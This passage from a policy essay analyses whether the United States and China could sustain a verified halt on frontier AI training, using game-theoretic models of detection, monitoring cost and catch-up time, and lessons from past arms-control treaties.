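Even in a less decisive race, states have ordinary economic reasons to continue. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which each country earns income until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when a restrained country earns at least as much in the meantime as one that accelerates. A slower pace might meet that condition, and a ban on large training runs could at least let today's AI services keep operating. Switching everything off would not meet it, because a country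 that cheated would have the whole market to itself.

Some people may prefer a mutual race even to a mutual halt. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. A government that expected large benefits from AI and little danger might also prefer the race. No inspection system could persuade it to halt, because even a verified halt by its rival would not be worth giving up its own AI.

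### Who is choosing, and what they believe

A state is made up of groups whose interests can differ. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, and that what helps a party win may not suit the country in the long run. AI companies also race each other, and a firm may want to slow down but fear its domestic competitors more than it fears China. A government can change companies' incentives by law, for example by fining any company that trains models above a limit, but nobody has the same authority over two governments.

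Officials also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Their essay for a general audience, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), concedes that this doesn't mean the threshold has been crossed, and that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing. Public opinion polls are only indirect evidence of what a president or party leader believes.

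Mutual restraint would require both governments to be worried. In the RAND example with g = 2, if one country puts the shared cost at 4 and the other puts it at 1, the second will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it would have preferred restraint. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore achieve little.

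Each government would also have trouble learning what the other believed. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it could gain by cheating and to stress how much it would lose if talks failed, but a government that planned to cheat would have reason to say the same things. A government can warn about AI risk without giving anything up, so a rival would learn more from seeing it accept limits that hurt its own companies.

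Governments could also reduce the harm from being cheated. In the starting case, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence needed from 67% to 50%. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Stronger cyber defences and nuclear forces that could survive an AI-assisted attack would help, and a country could start on both without its rival's agreement. But if the same defences made it safer for that country to attack, its rival's S would fall, and the rival would have more reason to keep racing.

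## When a mutual halt would hold

Two states that have agreed to a halt may each be tempted to carry on in secret. The halt will last only if inspectors are likely to discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond. How early they must discover it depends on how far behind the cheater starts, how much computing power it has, and how quickly its rival could resume work.

### How much detection is enough

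Compare a state that cheats with one that keeps the agreement. If nobody notices in time, the cheater gains G. If somebody does, its rival goes back to racing and the cheater loses L. With a chance d of timely detection, the expected result of cheating is:

(1 − d) × G − d × L

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which means:

d ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

In the notation of the two-state game, G is T − R and L is R − P. If R = 2.5, T = 3.2 and P = 1, then G = 0.7 and L = 1.5, and the chance of detection has to be at least:

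0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%

Inspectors who would miss two secret projects out of three could therefore still deter a government from starting one. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that perfect verification is impossible but unnecessary, as long as cheating is detectable and its consequences severe enough to make compliance the better choice. In a trust dilemma, G is zero or negative, so inspections only have to reassure each side that the other is complying.

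If G is 0.7, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might cheat because it overrated its own secrecy or wanted to win more than its rival had assumed. If G were 3, deterrence would require a 67% chance of detection. No government can measure its rival's G, so it would be wise to insist on a wide margin.

Detection also has to come within the response window, because proof of a violation takes nothing away from a cheater that has already overtaken its rival. The time needed to detect the breakout, plus the time the rival needs to restart, must be shorter than the time the cheater needs to get ahead. If the cheater needs 8.6 months, inspectors who can promise to find any violation within a year may arrive too late, and a discovery in the tenth month adds nothing to d.

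### How long the window stays open

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how this window changes during a halt. In the scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop trying to build more capable AI, but they keep serving customers and doing safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways. It does its own research, which goes faster with more chips and better models, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, then fades because there is less left to learn. In a simplified version with constant research speed, where u is diffusion divided by the follower's own research at the start:

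catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If u is 4, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind takes about a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Without diffusion, the follower would take only six months, because all its progress would come from its own research, which does not slow down.

While both sides comply, the gap in capability stays the same but the follower's stock of chips grows. In the model, four times as much compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that broke out on the first day of the halt would take 12 months to catch the leader, while one that first complied for 24 months would take 5.74 months.

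Gan then asks whether both states would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. In the model, survival is worth 1 and control of advanced AI is worth 4, with control split equally unless one state breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and halting subtracts 0.2. These assumptions produce the payoffs in the example above, along with S = 0.6 for a state that keeps waiting while its rival advances.

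A state that catches its rival breaking the halt gets 1 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting is better, so its threat to restart is credible, and without a credible threat, detection would not deter violations.

Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a state were cheating. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 × m. A mutual halt is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

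| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each state | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation could last until month 18.9 of the halt, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month halt would be so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two states would never agree to a halt. If the leader took two months to restart in response to cheating, cooperation could last only until month 10.9.

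### How far to trust the dates

These dates rest on assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every variant Gan tries that has a window. A mutual race remains possible even when both sides have every reason to cooperate.

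In one discouraging variant, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin. Between two equally capable states, a secret project would be ahead as soon as it made any progress, so whether an agreement could work depends on how big a lead would be decisive. No agreement works if six months is enough, but one could last 12.4 months if it takes 12. These results favour an early halt, before the weaker side catches up.

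Great danger makes states want a halt, but it can also make them unwilling to enforce one by racing. The AI Futures scenario is much more dangerous than the payoffs above imply, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level, a state that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. In a milder version, in which a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but a halt is worth so little that cooperation lasts only a few days at the original monitoring cost.

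States could extend the halt by agreeing to do equally good safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's example, it moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

The model probably overstates the danger of being overtaken. It treats this as a defeat, yet in Gan's own scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still wins the race because its research is much faster than the follower's. A temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it at once, for example in a cyberattack. The model probably understates the danger of monitoring, because its monitoring cost covers only resources. Katzke and Futerman point to work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. States may then prefer an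 arms race. The problem is worst for technologies like AI, whose permitted and forbidden uses look alike and which are built into many other systems. Checking that a data centre is switched off avoids much of this difficulty.

### If the supply of chips stops too

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing, and the proof depends on that growth. If chip production stopped when the halt began and operators installed no more chips, the follower's computing power would stop growing and the catch-up time would stay constant. Gan reports only a case of slower growth, in which the follower's research capacity grows half as fast and the initial catch-up time rises from 12 to 13.3 months. Setting growth to zero in the same equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the halt. Two states willing to pay for monitoring at the start would then still be willing years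 later.

Better software would still shorten the window, though much more slowly. If algorithms improve by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, and this is counted as extra compute, cooperation lasts about six years under Gan's equations at the original monitoring cost, instead of 19 months. This estimate is rough, and it would be far lower if AI systems were secretly doing the research. It still suggests that governments should also halt chip production if they want a halt in training to last more than a year or two.

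Governments could also set their limits by first deciding how much time they would need to react. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI. Limits would be strict enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research. The margin is that long because predictions of AI progress are so uncertain. If dangerous capabilities took one year to reach instead of an estimated three, institutions would still have time to react.

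With a target like this, governments can allow more chips if they permit only less capable models. The same essay suggests, as an illustration, that a halt with GPT-6 as the best permitted model might give the same breakout time as one with the less capable Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. Its author thinks that fully automated AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace, and therefore proposes that companies delete the weights of some existing models. But Barnett points out that nobody can prove every copy is gone. Cutting the number of chips is easier to check and would be a better basis for an agreement.

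### Idle chips and destroyed chips

A state that cuts its computing capacity first loses less if it seals its chips than if it destroys them, but sealing also lets a state break out of the halt faster.

| Situation | Sealed chips | Destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|
| One state cuts and its rival does not | It restarts in days or weeks | It needs years to replace them |
| A state breaks out using declared chips | It can start within days, though inspectors would notice | It cannot, unless it rebuilds first |
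| A state has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents | Its rival can answer with millions | It may have the largest cluster in the world |
| The agreement collapses | Both race at full strength almost at once | Both start again slowly |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a useful way to choose. They ask which kind of agreement gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. Cooperation has a value of 1 in their model, and both defeat and catastrophe have a value of 0. Keeping the agreement is better if:

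value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × defector's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state has reason to defect only if doing so gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this value. They also accept that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defection somewhat more tempting than in the formula.

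Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that rely on monitoring with agreements in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. If the chips block the work, a state that secretly found a way around the block would advance quickly while its rival's chips were still blocked. Under monitoring alone, either side can easily break the agreement, but the other can respond just as easily, so neither gains much by going first. They conclude that monitoring is probably more stable, unless a few hours of forbidden work could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present.

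The same reasoning favours sealing chips over destroying them while inspectors are still unsure how many each side has hidden. A hidden cluster gives the greatest advantage when the other side has no chips left to respond with. Once a thorough search had reduced that uncertainty, states could begin destroying chips with less risk. Gathering them at declared sites first would help. *Article V chip consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a proposed treaty, notes that this makes it easier to verify that chips are off and to destroy them later.

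Keeping chips is a risk if the agreement fails. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would even let both countries continue building data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that extra computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that chips are easier to guard than algorithms. It also calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would make a renewed race much faster. A colleague of the author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

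Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its sites against the other, so each would destroy its own as it left. Both would then rely on smaller stores of chips, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, also mentions kill switches that the rival would control.

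Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the extra chips matter little to someone who already thinks catastrophe is 99% likely, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress slow, because the chips would remove that obstacle. The objection is strong, because Plan A relies on two hostile governments to carry out an elaborate demolition when they trust each other least. Not building the extra chips would be safer and would also keep the response window from shrinking.

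Chips that accumulate during a halt also speed up development after the halt ends as planned. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that pauses for 12 months while its computing power grows. Pausing at the start lowers the total risk, although the laboratory later makes up some of the lost time. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk, because the laboratory spends the year holding a more dangerous model. The benefit of an early pause would shrink, and might disappear, if faster progress were disproportionately dangerous.

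### The order of cuts

A state can promise to cut its AI computing regardless of what its rival does, or only if its rival does the same. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in a prisoner's dilemma no promise by one side alone leads to mutual cooperation, but a conditional promise can. Fudan University describes a proposal of this kind, in which leading laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to verification.

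States could also divide the cuts into small matched steps. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that rivals accept gradual, reciprocal limits more readily than an immediate halt. Suppose two states with 10 million H100-equivalents each agree to seal a million at a time, and neither takes the next step until inspectors have confirmed the previous one. If one state stops cooperating, the other will have sealed at most a million more than its rival, and can unseal them within weeks.

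Small steps offer no such protection against hidden chips. Suppose one state has hidden 500,000 chips, equal to 5% of its rival's stock at the start. After nine steps, the rival has 1 million chips running and the cheater has 1.5 million. The search for hidden chips therefore has to become more thorough as the cuts get deeper.

Each side may also want to put off cuts as long as possible. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) analyses a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players earn points by disbanding their armies. In one stable outcome, everyone waits until the last turn to disarm, because anyone who disarms sooner loses territory. Players score more if they all disarm earlier, but this is stable only if they can join forces against anyone who rebuilds. For AI, that again suggests keeping some sealed chips until late in the process.

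The hardest question is what counts as an equal cut. Equal percentages would preserve the American lead in compute, and a common ceiling would remove it. In Gan's model, each choice affects the response window differently:

- **Equal percentages** reduce China's computing power too, so a secret Chinese project would take longer to catch up. Halving its compute would slow its own research by 29%. Gan finds that a 25% slowdown raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months.
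- **A ceiling at China's present level** leaves the Chinese catch-up time as it is but slows any secret American project, which would reassure Beijing.
- **A ceiling near the American level** would be the least stable, because China could build up to it and might then catch up in 4.4 months.

Equal percentages look best for stability only if the follower's motives are ignored. If the leader expects to win 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and Gan's limit falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. The same problem has a political side. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

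One compromise would be to start with equal percentages and move towards a common ceiling as inspections proved reliable. The United States would want something in return, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which need not involve AI. In their model, a leader that has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5 would join an equal agreement only if it thought a race carried at least a 17% chance of catastrophe. A good enough offer, on trade for example, would lower that figure.

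### States that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute, but not all. The two countries have received about 82% of what companies have delivered since 2022. If other countries' share of the stock at the end of 2026 matches their 18% share of deliveries, they will have over 9 million H100-equivalents, more than 100 times what a year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need.

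Companies would also have good reason to move. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Such a delay would drop the United States from first to fifth in Carnegie's ranking of places to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If only the United States and China stopped construction, developers would probably take their projects to countries like these.

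The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists several other ways outsiders could weaken a halt. They could recruit some of the few researchers who know how to advance frontier AI, host secret projects for member states, or improve algorithms so that dangerous training needed fewer chips. Their companies could offer AI services without the costs of complying, which would give companies in member states a reason to lobby against the agreement. Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, even harmless ones.

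MIRI's team would encourage states to join by offering access to the members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and would have richer members pay much of the cost of monitoring. Non-members would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, so that no state could join, collect chips and then leave with them.

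If the United States and China both took part in a halt, they could pressure most other countries to comply by withholding chips and trade. No country outside the agreement could make frontier chips, and most countries with many chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. This pressure would be much less effective if either the United States or China stayed out, because it could supply the other countries that refused to join. Withholding new chips also would not affect the millions already installed. The countries that host the largest clusters would therefore have to join at the start, or at least let inspectors in, before the United States and China made deep cuts of their own.

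## What nuclear, naval and chemical arms control shows

The results of past agreements to limit dangerous technologies are the best evidence of how a halt in AI computing might go. Those agreements worked best when they limited things that were large, slow to build and of little use to civilians. AI data centres are large and fairly slow to build, but most of their users are civilians.

| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How states checked | What happened |
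|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Battleships, by fixed ratio | Spies and newspapers | Japan withdrew with two years' notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors account for nuclear material | No state has built a bomb while a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | All biological weapons | No formal checks | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
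| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors watched the destruction | 2,692 missiles destroyed; the US later accused Russia of cheating and left |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Gases that damage the ozone layer | National reports and air samples | About 99% phased out |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles and bombers | Inspections and satellites | Both sides met the limits |
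| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | All chemical weapons | Inspectors visit arsenals and factories | All declared stocks destroyed, some hidden ones missed |

### Scrapping battleships by ratio

The Washington treaty is the closest precedent for cutting AI chips by agreed shares. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

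Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American code-breakers also helped by reading Japan's telegrams, which showed how far it would give way. A country that is behind may therefore accept a smaller share if the country ahead gives up something that worries it.

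The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that capital ships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could easily see them. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but was confident of noticing a large one. The biggest AI data centres today are similarly slow to build and easy to see.

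The navies soon built large numbers of heavy cruisers, which the treaty restricted less tightly. The treaty also let them turn some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan completed the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* this way, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. An agreement that released chips from banned training runs for other work would need to consider what that work might be.

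The naval limits held for about 14 years. Japan ended them openly, giving notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty two years later, so its rivals had time to prepare.

### Watching missiles leave the factory

Early agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The INF missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

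The two sides settled for narrower monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how about 30 inspectors lived beside a missile plant and watched its fence and gates without going inside. They checked anything leaving the plant that was big enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans also designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. Mauricio Baker wrote this study under contract to OpenAI and later led the one that proposed six layers of AI verification.

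By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846. The Soviet Union destroyed more because it had more, and neither kept any of the missiles the treaty banned. Under START I, which covered long-range weapons, American crews cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to photograph. Satellites couldn't confirm the destruction of AI chips, but inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers before they were shredded. Monitoring a site's exits would be harder than it was for missiles, because a person can carry a chip out in a bag, while moving a missile takes a lorry.

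Good inspections could not save the INF and New START treaties once a government no longer wanted them. Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating under INF, START I and its successor, New START. In 2014, 26 years after INF took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and Washington left the treaty in 2019. Worsening relations undermined New START. The two countries extended it by five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The extension ran out in February 2026.

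Political change can also make an agreement possible. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that leadership transitions and unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

### Keeping track of a scarce material

The NPT works on the same principle as compute control. The hardest step in making a nuclear bomb is obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA's inspectors track these materials rather than bomb designs. States that joined without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors check these declarations by counting and weighing containers, sealing them and installing cameras.

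The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting that a state has diverted this much. It usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. An AI agreement would need similar figures for the smallest group of chips worth hiding and how much time there would be to respond.

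IAEA safeguards have an excellent record at declared nuclear sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one. The agency's verification budget in 2022 was only about $150 million, about 0.02% of what the biggest technology companies were expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

The agency did much worse with undeclared sites. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. Iraq came close to succeeding, partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The outside world learned how close only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The original negotiators had assumed intelligence agencies would find any secret plants and report them.

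Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant to make such material while under the protocol. Iran did some undeclared nuclear work, but inspectors detected it from uranium particles. Even with these powers, inspectors need a long time to be certain. In 2021 the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol had undeclared material or activities.

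AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for, because a forbidden training run leaves no visible trace on a chip. The IAEA also had time to learn from its failure in Iraq, because Iraq's nuclear programme ended before it produced a bomb. A government that discovered a secret AI project after it had succeeded might not have time to correct its mistake.

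The NPT also shows that the rewards states offer one another for joining an agreement can help spread the weapons it is meant to limit. Dodge and Hochberg cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which shared civilian nuclear technology and training. Some of this ended up in weapons programmes. MIRI proposes giving members of an AI agreement access to shared computing clusters. This would carry less risk because the host could cut off a user at any time, but people trained through the scheme would keep their skills.

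### Chemical plants, germs and fridges

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry that can make both poisons and ordinary products from the same ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint-pen ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. The convention sorts such chemicals into lists and requires plants that handle more than a set amount to declare it, much as a compute threshold would. Before the pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visited about 240 industrial sites a year, under rules that let companies protect trade secrets. Private industry can operate under international inspection, although most chemical plants have far less to hide than a frontier AI laboratory.

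Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline. The convention's weakness has been hidden stocks. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's lists did not yet include Novichok. AI rules would have this problem too, since a new training method may not fit older definitions. Any member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

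The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe this explanation. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

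The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical reason not to accept a promise about AI without checks. It also weakens the hope that a large secret project would soon leak, because thousands of people kept this one going for over 15 years. However, Soviet scientists could not easily leave the country or speak to foreigners, and an AI agreement could try to make speaking out easier by protecting whistleblowers. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating while exposing commercial and military secrets.

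The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of countries giving up a profitable product. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in fridges and aerosol cans, and other gases that damage the ozone layer. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened the limits several times as evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved. Developing countries got extra time and money to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

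Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Giving up large training runs would be much harder for AI companies than giving up CFCs was for DuPont, the largest CFC maker. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could sell the substitutes, but nobody has a substitute for AI computing. Limits that start loose and tighten on a schedule might still suit AI, and so might restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement.

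### Why states usually fail to agree

The treaties above are exceptions, and most arms races have run without any agreement. Coe and Vaynman ask why, since both sides would usually be better off with the same balance of power at lower cost. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, so secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy.

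In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out a factor for impatience, the first state will comply if:

(q + (1 − q) × t) × D ≥ q × W − k

Here q is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, t is the chance that monitoring exposes it, and D is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying. W is how much better off it would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying. (Success also ends the deal, because the newly armed state will reveal its strength. That is why q appears on the left.)

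If D = 2, W = 10, k = 0.4 and q = 0.2, monitoring has to expose cheating at least 75% of the time. If the weapon takes longer to build, so that q is 0.1, 22% is enough. This lower threshold helps explain how spies alone could support a limit on battleships.

The second condition sets a maximum for t. More thorough monitoring reveals more, and beyond a certain point the monitoring state gains more by using what it has learned in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. If that point comes before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, no agreement is possible. If monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. This is a strong argument for the devices that protect secrets during inspections.

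Iraq after 1991 is the clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors needed access to both to be sure the programmes had stopped. But the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials mostly took his refusals to give access as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

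Between the world wars, British ministers opposed inspections of their army and air force because they feared that France would discover how weak Britain was and stop relying on its promise of protection. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examined, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Baker is more hopeful and thinks that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. But Baker examined inspection systems that states had agreed to build, while Coe and Vaynman also looked at negotiations that failed. Coe and Vaynman are therefore a better guide to whether governments would allow inspections, though Baker is better on whether inspections could work.

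### Data centres that also serve the military

The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and companies in China supply the Chinese armed forces. An inspector in a commercial data centre might learn how much computing the military used, and would certainly learn how the site gets its power and cooling, which would help an enemy destroy it in a war.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. In a later chapter for Perry World House, they put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on different hardware. This might help with limits on AI weapons, but it would do little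 for a halt meant to prevent a loss of control, because a civilian model could be just as dangerous.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests a partial solution. Inspectors had thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but much less to military bases, where they might have gathered targeting information for a later attack. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly monitor commercial clusters closely while each military kept a small number of unmonitored chips. An allowance of 10,000 H100s would be fairly safe under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the chips would take about eight years to reach it. The same allowance would be far too large under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the chips could reach in three days.

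States could also ban a technology's civilian uses along with its military ones. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies would not have needed to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, but every economy would have lost its lorries. Switching off all large AI data centres would likewise make inspections simpler but harm every economy much more than banning only military use.

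### How chips compare with missiles and plutonium

| | INF missiles | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 2,692 destroyed | 8 kg of plutonium is enough to matter | About 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 |
| Size | Several metres long | A few kilograms, but radioactive | A person can carry one |
| Commercial value | None | Fuel for power stations | About $31,000 per H100 in 2025 |
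| How long it stays useful | Decades | Thousands of years or more | About four years in frontier training, longer for other work |
| Telling permitted from forbidden use | Easy, because every missile is forbidden | Fairly easy, because inspectors can measure enrichment | Hard when the chip is running, easy when it is off |

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, so the number of chips is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a host had replaced 1% of its chips with dummies, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, which is about the standard the IAEA sets itself. The IAEA combines close checks of a random sample with quick, rough measurements of many more containers, and chip inspectors could do the same.

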